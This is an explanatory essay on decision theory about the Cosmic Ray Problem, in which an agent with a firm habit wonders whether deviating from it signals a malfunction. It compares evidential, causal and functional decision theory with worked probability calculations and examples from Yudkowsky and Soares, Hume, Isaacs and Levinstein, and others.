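# Reasoning about what would follow if an agent broke its habit

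## The problem: an agent that would act otherwise only if something had gone wrong

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should choose when it cannot be sure what each option will lead to. In most versions, the agent imagines taking each option, estimates how well things would go, and picks the option with the best estimate. Because it takes only one option, the other estimates concern acts that never happen. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about how the agent should make those estimates.

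Part of that argument concerns agents with very firm habits. A habit here is a settled pattern that makes one act nearly certain in a given situation, whether or not it is the best act. When a habit is firm enough, the only likely cause of a deviation may be a malfunction, meaning a fault that makes the agent act against its own decision, such as a seizure or a cosmic ray (a fast particle from space) striking the brain. An agent like this might consider the unusual act and reason, "If I did that, I would be damaged." The puzzle is whether the agent should expect this, and whether it may count that expectation against the act.

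### Two cases

The best-known example is the Cosmic Ray Problem, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice. If she finds out that this has happened, she will need a hospital check-up, which costs $1,000. The question is which of the two sums she should take.

Nothing in that statement mentions a habit. Yudkowsky and Soares add one when they discuss the case: suppose that, in the agent's own picture of the world, she almost always takes the $1. Then whenever she does take the $100, a ray has struck her, and she ends up $900 out of pocket. If she judges the $100 by the company it usually keeps, she will leave it on the table. (The statement fits the opposite habit just as well. For an agent who almost always takes the $100, taking the $1 is the sign of a ray.)

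The ray is there to keep the probability of taking the $100 above zero. An agent who is certain she will take the $1 gives taking the $100 a probability of zero. Probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined, because the definition divides by the probability of that event, so she can't work out what to expect on learning that she took the $100. The usual reply is that nobody should be so certain, since a stray ray could always strike at the key moment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and base the dilemma on that possibility.

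*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had sketched this trap two years earlier. It describes an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it had taken the best action, the agent would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, since the rays would have compromised it. The cost in this version is whatever the agent would pay for the reset, rather than a fixed hospital bill.

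Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, proposed a variant in an exchange about bets under Abram Demski's post *Dutch-Booking CDT*. The agent chooses between two paths. Going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray is worth −1,000. The agent slightly prefers the left path and nearly always takes it. Most of its tiny probability of going right comes from cases in which a ray hits it and causes it to take the worse path.

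The habits in the two cases differ. In the Cosmic Ray Problem the habit may favour the worse act, and Yudkowsky and Soares specify that it does. They give no reason why anyone would habitually take $1 over $100; the pattern holds by "pure statistical happenstance". Appel's agent has its habit because left is better. Worrying about rays costs the first agent $99 every time she chooses, but Appel's agent loses nothing by it, because the worry only gives it another reason to do what it already had reason to do. Appel's case is therefore better for studying the expectation by itself, while the dollar case shows that the expectation can lead an agent to choose the worse act.

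### Three questions about the right-hand path

Appel's agent rarely goes right, and when it does, a ray is usually the cause. An observer who sees it go right can therefore sensibly conclude that a ray hit it. This is ordinary reasoning from an effect to its probable cause, and it doesn't depend on any view of how agents should choose.

Suppose the agent went left as usual, and that evening somebody asks how the day would have gone had it turned right. The answer depends on how much of the real day we hold fixed. The agent's brain was healthy and its habit was firm all morning, and it isn't clear that we can hold both facts fixed and still have it turn right.

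The agent at the fork has not moved yet, so it has no deviation to explain and no finished day to look back on. It still has to estimate the value of going right before it can compare the paths. It could borrow the observer's conclusion and treat the right-hand path as the path of agents with damaged brains. Or it could reason like the person in the evening who imagines the brain still healthy and asks only what lies along the path. Most of the dispute is over which of these it should do, and a person can be quite sure about how the observer should reason while remaining unsure about the agent.

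### Supposing that something is so, and supposing that it had been

Behind these questions lie two ways of supposing the same thing. The usual illustration, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

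We know that somebody killed Kennedy, so if Oswald didn't, someone else did, and the sentence with "didn't" is true. But as far as we know, Oswald acted alone and no second gunman was waiting, so the sentence with "hadn't" seems to be false. The example goes back to a 1970 paper by the philosopher Ernest Adams, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's own sentences were about whether Kennedy would be alive today.

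Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, explain the difference by which beliefs each kind of supposing lets us keep. When we suppose as actual that Oswald didn't shoot the president, we treat this as new evidence and add it to everything else we believe, including that someone did. When we suppose it as a counterfactual, we set that belief aside. We start from how things stood before the shot, leave the shot out, and work out what would have happened next.

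Their other example is closer to the fork in the path. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, alone in his office in the 1970s, the Russians would have retaliated and devastation would have followed. But if he did in fact press it, the failsafes must have kicked in and Nixon must have called it off in time, because there was no nuclear war. Supposing that the event actually happened leads us to infer something we didn't see, because something has to reconcile the button press with the peace we know about. In the same way, a ray reconciles the right turn of Appel's agent with its firm habit of going left.

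Whether someone can draw such a conclusion depends on what else they know. Elstein and Williams compare the sentence "If the Bolsheviks did not shoot the Romanovs, someone else did". It fails for a person whose only evidence that anyone shot the Russian royal family is evidence that the Bolsheviks did. If that person supposed that the Bolsheviks did not shoot them, they might well conclude that nobody did. Likewise, a ray is the natural explanation of a right turn only for someone who has reason to think that the agent did not simply change its mind.

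An unusual act can also be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a rational agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that she picked up the $1, we would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But suppose she took the $100. If she had taken the $1 instead, she would have been poorer.

### Expected utility and three rules for choosing

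Decision theorists quantify this with expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is if the agent does the act. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. She values studying and passing at 1, studying and failing at −8, passing without studying at 5, and failing without studying at −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

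The phrase "if she studies" causes no trouble there, because studying itself raises her chance of passing. But when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause, we have to choose which way to suppose that the act happens.

Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent evaluates each act by supposing that she actually does it. She asks how much utility she would expect on learning that she had done the act, taking into account whatever it reveals about its causes. This is the conditional expectation E(U | act), where U is utility and the bar means "given". She picks the act for which it is highest.

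**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the rule of judging an act only by what it would cause. An agent that follows CDT holds fixed everything the act does not affect and picks the act with the highest E(U | do(act)). The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention, which sets a variable in a causal model by hand. The model has an equation for each variable that determines its value from its causes. To intervene on the act, one replaces the act's equation with the chosen value and lets the change spread to whatever the act influences, while the causes of the act stay as they were. E(U | do(act)) is one kind of counterfactual expectation, which is what one expects would happen if the agent did the act, given some rule about what to hold fixed.

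Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, illustrates the difference between the two quantities with a population in which a genetic lesion makes people more prone to both smoking and cancer. E(U | smoking) is the average utility of the people who actually smoke, an unusually large share of whom have the lesion. E(U | do(smoking)) is what the average utility would be if an outside force made everyone smoke without changing their genes. The ray in Appel's case plays the same role as the lesion, because it sends the agent to the right and also does harm of its own.

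Elstein and Williams present EDT and CDT as sharing a single formula and differing only in the kind of supposition that supplies the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are good signs, with efficacious acts, which produce good results, though very often the same act is both.

**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. Its follower thinks of her decision as the output of a procedure, much as 7,336 is the output of any working calculator that adds 6,288 and 1,048. She compares the possible outputs by what would follow if the procedure gave each one everywhere it is run. Suppose a reliable predictor has modelled her reasoning, guessed her decision and set out prizes to match. A follower of CDT holds the prizes fixed when she imagines choosing differently, whereas a follower of FDT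 imagines that the guess, and so the prizes, would have been different too. Schwarz, a critic of the theory, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that under CDT the agent considers what might happen if she chose A or B, while under FDT she considers what would happen if the right choice according to FDT were A or B.

Nobody makes predictions in the Cosmic Ray Problem, so CDT and FDT agree on it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, agents who follow either theory take the $100, while an EDT agent who believes she has the habit takes the $1. CDT and FDT still differ slightly in where they intervene. CDT intervenes on the act itself, so no ray can reverse it, while FDT intervenes on the decision, so a ray may still reverse the act. Rays are so rare that the difference in expected utility is tiny.

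### The size of the gap

With Appel's figures, the two expectations can be far apart. Suppose one agent in a million meets a ray. Setting the act to "right" by hand doesn't change the chance of meeting one, so the counterfactual expectation is −10 − 1,000 × 0.000001, or −10.001. The conditional expectation depends on the share of right turns that involve a ray. If that share is close to 1, the expectation is close to −1,010.

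| | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual expectation, E(U \| do(act)) | about 0 | about −10 |
| Conditional expectation, E(U \| act) | about 0 | about −1,010 |

The larger figure depends on the share of right turns that rays cause, not on how rare rays are. If rays struck only one agent in a billion, the conditional expectation would still be about −1,010, provided that every other cause of a right turn was much rarer. If half of all right turns came from agents who felt like a change, it would be −510.

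Appel's agent goes left under either calculation. The two calculations would give different answers only if someone paid the agent more than 10 but less than 1,010 to go right. Appel pointed out that a payment that makes the right-hand path better also removes the reason to think that only a damaged agent would take it.

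## The view that a deviation is evidence of damage

When a friend who never misses an appointment fails to turn up, we wonder whether she is ill, but we wouldn't wonder that about a friend who forgets half her appointments. The firmer a pattern is, the more we learn from an exception to it, and the more willing we are to believe that the exception has an unusual cause.

### Hume on odd behaviour

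David Hume made this way of thinking part of a general account of human action in "Of Liberty and Necessity", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He held that motives produce actions as regularly as physical causes produce their effects, and that we count on this regularity whenever we deal with other people. To explain apparent exceptions, he compares odd behaviour to a stopped clock. A peasant can only say that the clock doesn't usually go right, but a clockmaker knows that the spring always pushes on the wheels in the same way, so he looks for an obstruction, perhaps a grain of dust. Hume thinks we should look for a hidden cause in people too. If an obliging man gives a peevish answer, he has toothache or hasn't had his dinner.

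Later in the section, an honest and wealthy friend comes to Hume's house. Hume is as sure that this man won't stab him for his silver inkstand as he is that his new, solidly built house won't fall down. An imagined objector says that a sudden frenzy may have seized the friend, and Hume replies that an earthquake may also shake the house to pieces. Hume is discussing how sure we can be beforehand, but the same reasoning can be used to explain an act afterwards. If the friend did draw a knife, frenzy would be among the first explanations to come to mind, since a rich and honest man has so little reason to kill for an inkstand.

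These examples don't quite show that a deviation means damage. The man with toothache is irritable, but no fault stops him from saying what he means to say. The hidden cause can also be a happy one, as when Hume's dull fellow is unusually lively because he has just had good news. And Hume admits that some people follow no fixed rule. So he gives us a reason to look for a hidden cause when someone breaks a firm pattern. Whether that cause is likely to be a malfunction depends on what else could have produced the act, and how often it does.

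All of Hume's cases also involve one person watching another. Under EDT, the agent can draw the same conclusion about herself that an observer would, but before she acts, and weigh it in her choice.

### Why the agent might borrow the observer's conclusion

The online essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes the intuition behind this view, which is that we should reason about the consequences of an act as we would about any new information. Similarly, a doctor shouldn't ignore a symptom just because it didn't cause the disease. The intuition is a natural starting point, but the essay says it is probably wrong because of Troll Bridge, a puzzle about an agent and a bridge.

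A more careful version comes from two critics of EDT, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. If you want to know how much utility you would get from an act, they observe, you only want to consider the possible worlds in which you do it. The probability of a ray in those worlds is simply its probability given the act. In their notation EDT and CDT differ in a single term. Let K stand for the facts that an act does not affect. Then:

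- EDT: value of act A = the sum, over each possible K, of Pr(K | A) × the average utility of A when K holds
- CDT: value of act A = the sum, over each possible K, of Pr(K) × the average utility of A when K holds

In the Cosmic Ray Problem, K is whether a ray has struck. Under both theories, a struck agent who takes the $100 ends up with −$900 and a healthy one with $100. The theories differ only in how much weight they give the struck agent.

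### How firm the habit has to be

Suppose that a ray reverses the agent's decision with probability p, whichever way she has decided, and that she decides on the $100 with probability q. She can end up holding the $100 in two ways. She may decide on the $1 and have a ray reverse the decision, which has probability p(1 − q). Or she may decide on the $100 and meet no ray, which has probability (1 − p)q. Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from an effect to the probability of its cause, gives the rays' share of the total:

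P(ray | takes $100) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If p is one in a million and a billion agents make the choice, rays strike about 1,000 of them. If q is also one in a million, about 1,000 others decide on the $100 of their own accord, so half of the agents who take the $100 need to go to hospital. The expected value of taking it is then 100 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −$400. If q is instead one in 10,000, about 100,000 agents decide on the $100, and those struck by rays make up only about 1% of the agents who take it, so the expected value rises to about $90.

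An EDT agent's choice changes somewhere between those two values of q. For an agent with this habit, taking the $1 is worth almost exactly $1, because a ray almost never causes her to take it. The $100 is $99 more, so she leaves it only if the expected hospital bill from taking it is above $99, which means that P(ray | takes $100) must be above 0.099. When p and q are both small, this probability is close to p/(p + q), so she leaves the $100 only if q is below about 9.1p.

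| Chance of deciding on the $100 (q) | P(ray \| takes $100) | Expected value of taking the $100 | EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | −$400 | $1 |
| 9.1 in 1,000,000 | 0.099 | $1 | either |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | $9 | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | $90 | $100 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.000001 | almost $100 | $100 |

That is an extraordinarily firm habit. An agent who made this choice once a day would have to decide to take the $100 less than once in 300 years, and it is hard to see how she could have evidence that her habit was that firm. If malfunctions were more common, a less firm habit would be enough. For example, if a fault reversed one decision in a thousand, an EDT agent would leave the $100 if she decided to take it less than about once in 110 occasions.

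The size of the bill also matters. If the better act brings in an extra g dollars and the bill is C dollars, the agent rejects the better act when q is below p(C − g)/g. With a bill of $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of rays, even an agent who decides on the $100 once in a hundred times will reject it. If the bill is under $99, she will take the $100 however rarely she usually decides on it.

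The calculation also depends on what the agent takes as her evidence. Here she conditions on taking the $100, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares set up EDT. If she conditioned on deciding to take it instead, the probability of a ray would stay at one in a million, because rays are no more common among agents who decide on the $100 than among agents who decide on the $1. She would then take the $100.

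### Habits that confirm themselves

The table treats q as a number given to the agent. But if she follows EDT, her belief about q determines her decision, and her decision determines the actual value of q.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their EDT agent Eve. Suppose Eve believes that she hardly ever chooses the $100. She concludes that taking it would probably mean a trip to hospital, so she always chooses the $1, which makes her belief true.

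If Eve instead believes that taking the $1 is the sign of a ray, taking it looks like a loss of $999. She takes the $100, and this belief is true too. Beliefs between these two extremes are unstable, except at the exact point where she is indifferent. For example, if she thinks that she decides on the $100 one time in 10,000, she values it at $90 and decides on it, which shows that her estimate was much too low. Two agents could therefore follow the same theory, face the same rays and have equally accurate beliefs, and one of them would still be $99 poorer after nearly every choice.

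A belief that confirms itself isn't always a mistake. In *An odd decision theory*, Pruss (2025) imagines a single chance to taste one of two strange ice creams, oyster or sea urchin. People with a certain gene tend to choose oyster and would dislike sea urchin, and the reverse is true of people without it. Choosing either flavor is therefore a sign that you will like it, so you will be glad of your choice before you taste it. Pruss suspects that neither choice is wrong.

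He suggests testing an option by supposing that you have chosen it, updating your beliefs on that, and asking whether CDT would now permit it. Both ice creams pass this test, but Eve's $1 fails. Once she has taken the $1, she can be almost certain that no ray struck her, in which case she would have done better with the $100. The $100 passes even if taking it convinces her that a ray has struck, because she must then pay the hospital anyway and is better off with the larger sum. The gene makes one flavour better than the other, but $100 is better than $1 whether or not a ray has struck.

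Eve's experience won't change her mind, because every time she finds the $100 in her hand, a hospital bill follows, as she expected. This provides an argument for the evidential view. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, proposes that an agent's expectations about its acts should not be open to systematic correction. If the results of an act keep differing from what the agent expected, the expectation was wrong.

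His example is a game of matching pennies in which the agent picks heads or tails and an opponent who has already seen the pick makes it lose, so the agent always gets 0. A CDT agent that can't predict its own pick may keep expecting 1/2, since whichever side it picks, the other side would have won. If the agent is offered 1/4 to sit the game out, it will refuse if it expects 1/2, while an agent that expects 0 will accept and do better.

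By this standard, Eve's forecast of −$900 looks good, and a forecast of $100 would have been wrong every time she took the $100. But Demski warns that the argument covers only acts the agent keeps taking, and does not constrain its beliefs about acts it never takes. Eve's record contains only occasions when a ray moved her hand, and none when she decided to take the $100.

### The charge that Eve can't break the pattern

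Yudkowsky and Soares think Eve goes wrong because, when she imagines an act, she assumes that every correlation between the act and the rest of the world persists, even where no mechanism maintains it. They contrast her with Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. If Carl or Fiona is warned that they only ever take the $100 when a ray hits them, they will ignore the warning and take the money, which makes the warning false.

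This complaint is stronger than saying that Eve is too gloomy. The $100 is linked to the rays only because she keeps choosing the $1, so she is treating the link as fixed when her own decision could end it. A smoker would make much the same mistake if she reasoned that she would only ever quit if she were dying, and that quitting was therefore a bad sign.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that other people can exploit the failing. In a problem they take from Soares and Fallenstein, Eve hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether Eve would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only when either there are no termites and Eve will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this.

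Eve receives the letter and pays, reasoning that if she pays, she has no termites. But paying can't remove termites. An agent who always pays gets the letter only when her house has no termites, and an agent who always refuses gets it only when her house is infested. Their houses are infested equally often, but the one who pays loses $1,000 per letter.

### Are Eve's beliefs to blame?

In the online discussion of Appel's two paths, one participant defended EDT by blaming the beliefs that the story gives the agent. The agent is very confident of going left but goes right, so the participant argued that its degrees of belief were unsound and that the fault lies in its model of the world rather than in EDT. This is a fair complaint if somebody has paid the agent to go right because, as Appel noted, a large enough payment would make a healthy agent go right too.

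The complaint doesn't apply to Eve. She is confident that she will take the $1, and she does. Her belief about the rays is also accurate. If she made the choice a billion times, she would take the $100 about 1,000 times, each time because of a ray. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that her fears are correct, and that they are correct because she acts on them.

They are more lenient about the older problem of the lesion that leads to both smoking and cancer. An EDT agent refuses to smoke there, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. But if everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking couldn't be a sign of anything. The correlation must come from people who decide in some other way, and the agent mustn't know this. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the story gives Eve false information, and they recommend that philosophers drop it. The same defence won't work with the rays, because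 the more faithfully Eve follows EDT from her pessimistic starting point, the closer the link between the $100 and the rays comes to being perfect. The defence is even weaker in the termite problem, since anyone who receives the letter and pays has no termites, whatever her habits are.

An evidentialist can still ask how Eve got her habit. If she had started out with ordinary uncertainty about what she would do, she would have taken the $100 on the first day and every day after, so somebody must have given her a very peculiar belief about herself. The comparison with Carl may also be unfair. Isaacs and Levinstein raise a similar objection to a case of Ian Wells's in which an EDT agent is certain to end up poorer than a CDT agent. They argue that the two agents face different decision problems because they expect different things of themselves. Carl, who knows that he takes the $100, and Eve,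 who knows that she takes the $1, differ in the same way. If Eve believed, as Carl does of himself, that she would take the $100, she would take it too.

This explains how Eve got into her position, but it doesn't give her a reason to stay there. Following the philosopher James Joyce, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT can hardly be the correct theory of rational choice if its agents do well only when someone else works out the best act for them and then persuades them that they will choose it. The person at the fork wants advice about which way to go, and "it depends on which way you expect to go" is poor advice when one path is plainly better.

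The evidentialist also can't easily tell Eve to think better of herself because doing so would lead to better decisions. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay about how EDT agents should form beliefs about their own place in the world, argues that basic epistemic principles can justify such beliefs, and that an agent shouldn't change how it forms them merely to make better decisions. By that standard, Eve should believe what her record supports, which is that she takes the $1.

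So the reply works only where the agent's beliefs are false, but Eve's beliefs are true and her arithmetic is correct. A committed evidentialist can accept the result and point out that everyone with Eve's habit who takes the $100 does end up worse off. But then he has to say that it is sensible for a healthy woman choosing between two banknotes to take the smaller one.

### Paying for better news

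David Lewis, a defender of CDT, complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right but chose a poor example, and they offer a better one. Their example, like the ray case, depends on an agent's confident prediction of its own conduct.

Kidnappers toss a fair coin. On heads they will free John, and on tails they will torture him. First he goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with probability 90% and red with probability 10%. If it landed tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round. The kidnappers then wipe his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he has just seen red. Should he pay?

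If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it in the first round, so red is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the brightness of the light also varies, so that John never has exactly the same experience twice, the probability of torture given that he pays is about 86.7%. A reduction of more than three percentage points seems well worth a dollar, so an EDT agent pays.

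The coin, of course, has already landed. Evidentialists in John's position suffer torture exactly as often as everyone else. They see more red lights, so each red light is less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that forecasts your migraines to send you some false warnings as well, so that each warning will worry you less. (EDT doesn't recommend buying the false warnings. It would, however, count it as good news to learn that you had bought them in the past, and John's dollar buys him evidence of just that kind.)

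Eve similarly gives up $99 so that her choice will almost never be a sign of a ray. An agent who always decides on the $1 and an agent who always decides on the $100 are hit by rays equally often, in one choice in a million. Counting the hospital bills, the first averages just under $1 a choice and the second just under $100.

Evidentialists have traditionally answered their critics by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They have in mind Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. EDT agents leave the $1,000 and tend to get the million. Isaacs and Levinstein turn the question against evidentialists, since in John's cell the people who pay end up a dollar or two poorer and no safer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) gives another case, with choices spread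 over time, in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He gives such comparisons little weight, because for almost any two theories there are cases that favour each. That seems right, so Eve's being poorer can't settle the matter alone. Her reason for paying counts more heavily against her, because she pays only to change what her choice indicates.

John has some defences that Eve lacks. On one minority view about self-locating belief (belief about who or when one is), the red light is equally bad news whether or not he pays, though this defence fails if the light's brightness varies. Arif Ahmed, a leading evidentialist, has argued that a theory should be called ostrich-like only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but reply that John wastes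 his dollar whatever the mistake is called. They also grant that requiring choices to be ratifiable might change EDT's verdict, though they doubt this requirement for other reasons.

A more direct repair changes the numbers that go into the formula. *Egan and Agents*, a paper defending a modified EDT, proposes a test for cases in which an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause and the ordinary calculation would mislead the agent. In those cases the agent replaces her own conditional credences with equal "fictive" ones. Eve would pretend that a ray has the same probability, x, whichever note she takes. The $100 is then worth 100 − 1,000x and the $1 is worth 1 − 1,000x, so the $100 is worth $99 more whatever x is. She gets the $100, but only because her calculation leaves out what she believes a deviation would reveal about her.

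## The view that the act should be imagined without the damage

An agent who follows CDT also gives a ray strike the same probability whichever note she takes, but she doesn't have to pretend anything. She can agree that, given her habit, anyone who saw her take the $100 should suspect a ray. She ignores that suspicion when she compares the notes, because taking a note can't make a ray strike.

Her causal model of the Cosmic Ray Problem has three rules:

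- A ray strikes with probability p, whatever she decides.
- She takes the note she decided on, unless a ray strikes, in which case she takes the other one.
- She gets the value of the note she takes, minus $1,000 if a ray struck.

The ray and the decision both lead to the act, and the ray also leads to the hospital. To imagine taking the $100, she crosses out the second rule and writes "she takes the $100" in its place. The first rule stays, so the probability of a ray is still p:

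- Taking the $100 is worth 100 − 1,000p.
- Taking the $1 is worth 1 − 1,000p.

The expected hospital bill is the same on both lines, so the $100 is better by $99. Neither line includes the firmness of her habit, which settled the matter for Eve.

She could even do without the ray, which is there to keep the probability of taking the $100 above zero. An intervention works on an act of probability zero too, since it never divides by the act's probability. (Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that certainty traps an EDT agent in the first place. Many writers have denied that the value of an act must be undefined when its probability is zero, and he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below a defined one.)

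### Setting the decision instead of the act

A person can decide to take a note but can't directly place it in her own hand, because a ray may interfere after she decides. A follower of FDT therefore sets only her decision and leaves the other rules unchanged.

If she decides on the $100, she gets it with probability 1 − p. With probability p she ends up with the $1 and a hospital bill, a loss of $999. If she decides on the $1, a ray leaves her with the $100 and the bill, a loss of $900. So:

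- Deciding on the $100 is worth 100(1 − p) − 999p = 100 − 1,099p.
- Deciding on the $1 is worth 1(1 − p) − 900p = 1 − 901p.

The difference is 99 − 198p, so she should decide on the $100 whenever p is below one half.

| Chance of a ray (p) | Advantage of the $100 if she sets the act | Advantage of the $100 if she sets the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $99 | $98.9998 |
| 1 in 10 | $99 | $79.20 |
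| 1 in 2 | $99 | $0 |
| 6 in 10 | $99 | −$19.80 |

The gap of 198p comes from the swapped notes. A ray costs her $99 if she decided on the $100 and earns her $99 if she decided on the $1. Stipulating the act rules out the swap, so only the hospital bill remains. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the gap is a fiftieth of a cent. It matters only for someone who often takes the note she decided against. If that happens six times in ten, she should decide on the $1, because that makes her more likely to get the $100.

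The choice of where to intervene would matter much more if the hospital couldn't detect rays and instead charged anyone whose act didn't match her decision. Suppose an agent with Eve's habit imagines taking the $100 but holds her decision fixed at the usual $1. The act and the decision then don't match, so she expects to pay $1,000, and the $100 is worth about −$900 to her. She would leave it, as Eve does, though she has concluded nothing about rays. If she instead imagines deciding to take the $100, her hand follows that decision unless a ray strikes, so the $100 is again the better choice.

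People disagree about whether a follower of CDT would ever reason that way. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal decision theorists of asking us to imagine a different physical act while the agent's decision function still gives its old output. Schwarz replies that nobody asks this. He writes that when we consider what would happen if you took one box in Newcomb's problem, we consider a case in which your decision function outputs one-boxing. An agent who followed Schwarz's account would imagine deciding to take the $100 as well as taking it, so there would be no mismatch for the hospital to charge her for.

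### What does the ray reverse?

The calculation for the decision assumes that the ray strikes after the agent decides but before her hand moves. In the original problem, which is vaguer, the ray makes the agent do "the opposite of what she would have done otherwise". This could mean the opposite of what she has just decided or the opposite of what she would have decided.

In *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), the online writer Shmi adopts the reading on which the agent tries to take one note, finds the other in her hand and realises that something has gone wrong. Shmi assumes that this mistake is equally likely whichever note the agent tries for, and concludes that trying for the $100 pays better as long as p is under 50%. This is the FDT threshold, but Shmi reaches it without appealing to interventions. On Shmi's view, agents cannot change the world by deciding, and only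 learn from a decision which possible world they are in. So Shmi lists the possible worlds, with a probability and a payoff for each, and compares those in which the agent tries for the $100 with those in which she tries for the $1.

Chris Leong, another online writer on decision theory, asked Shmi in 2019 why the $1,000 check-up played no part in the answer. Leong thought it was right to leave it out, but wanted to know what general rule allowed this, and whether the rule would still work if the hospital charged $999 to people who chose the $1, and $1,000 to everyone else. Shmi answered that a ray is equally likely whatever the agent decides, so the check-up can't favour either decision. Leong replied that removing the $1,000 also removes the difficult part of the problem, so solving the rest doesn't count for much.

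Shmi's reading gives an easy answer to Leong's question about the two prices. Each decision is charged p times the bill that would follow from it. Equal bills cancel out, and bills that differ by $1 shift the comparison by p dollars, or a ten-thousandth of a cent when rays strike one agent in a million.

But Leong is right that the answer depends mostly on the reading. Suppose the ray strikes earlier and changes the decision itself. A woman who would have decided on the $1 now sincerely decides on the $100, takes it, and learns about the ray only afterwards. If nothing else makes her decide on the $100, everyone like her who tries for it has been struck. Sorting the possible worlds by what the agent tries to do no longer helps, because trying for the $100 now goes with a loss of $900. A list of worlds gives Eve's answer here, unless it also includes some way of removing the link between the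 ray and the decision.

Intervening on the decision lets us imagine the act without the damage. The intervention replaces whatever normally produces the decision, including the ray, and leaves the chance of a ray at p. The two options are then worth 100 − 1,000p and 1 − 1,000p, as they were when she set the act.

A commenter on *Decisions are not about changing the world* raises a related difficulty with turning Shmi's list into a program. The program could estimate what would follow if it gave each possible output. The commenter warns that one leading method for making such estimates behaves unpredictably when the supposed event is very rare, and likens this to the Cosmic Ray Problem.

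### A correlation with no exceptions

An agent who follows CDT or FDT and ignores the warning about rays would soon prove it false. A woman might have faced the choice a million times and taken the $100 only once, when a ray struck. If she then takes it on purpose ten days in a row and no ray strikes, a ray will account for only one of the eleven times she has taken it.

On the first of those ten mornings, however, her only evidence is her record, in which the $100 has always led to the hospital. She still puts the chance of a ray at one in a million, so she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

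Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss this worry, because they make a similar complaint about CDT. They imagine that Carl, their CDT agent, meets a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken only the closed box, Carl says he would have left with nothing. He is imagining that a predictor who never errs would have erred the one time he acted differently. In their view, Carl preserves too few correlations and Eve too many, so they need a way to tell which ones an agent should preserve. They can't simply choose the correlations that have never failed, since that is true of both the predictor and the ray.

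*Counterfactuals: Smoking Lesion vs. Newcomb's* (Leong, 2019) makes the two cases as similar as possible. In its version of the lesion story, everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody else does either. Anyone who smokes therefore gets a small pleasure but also cancer, just as anyone who takes both boxes from a perfect predictor gains $1,000 but misses $1 million. Leong still treats the cases differently, because some connections are tighter than others. The lesion affects the brain by releasing hormones, and we can imagine the hormones failing to arrive. It is much harder to imagine a decision separated from the brain that makes it.

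Yudkowsky and Soares look for a mechanism that would preserve the correlation if the agent chose differently. The predictor's model of the agent's reasoning is such a mechanism, but a cosmic ray has no such model. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues against FDT but similarly describes FDT agents as differing from CDT agents only in taking account of correlations that depend on the output of their own algorithm.

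People also look for a mechanism behind everyday correlations. A caretaker whose fire alarm has only ever rung during fires can press the test button without expecting a fire. The alarm's record contains no tests, just as the woman's record contains no deliberate choices of the $100.

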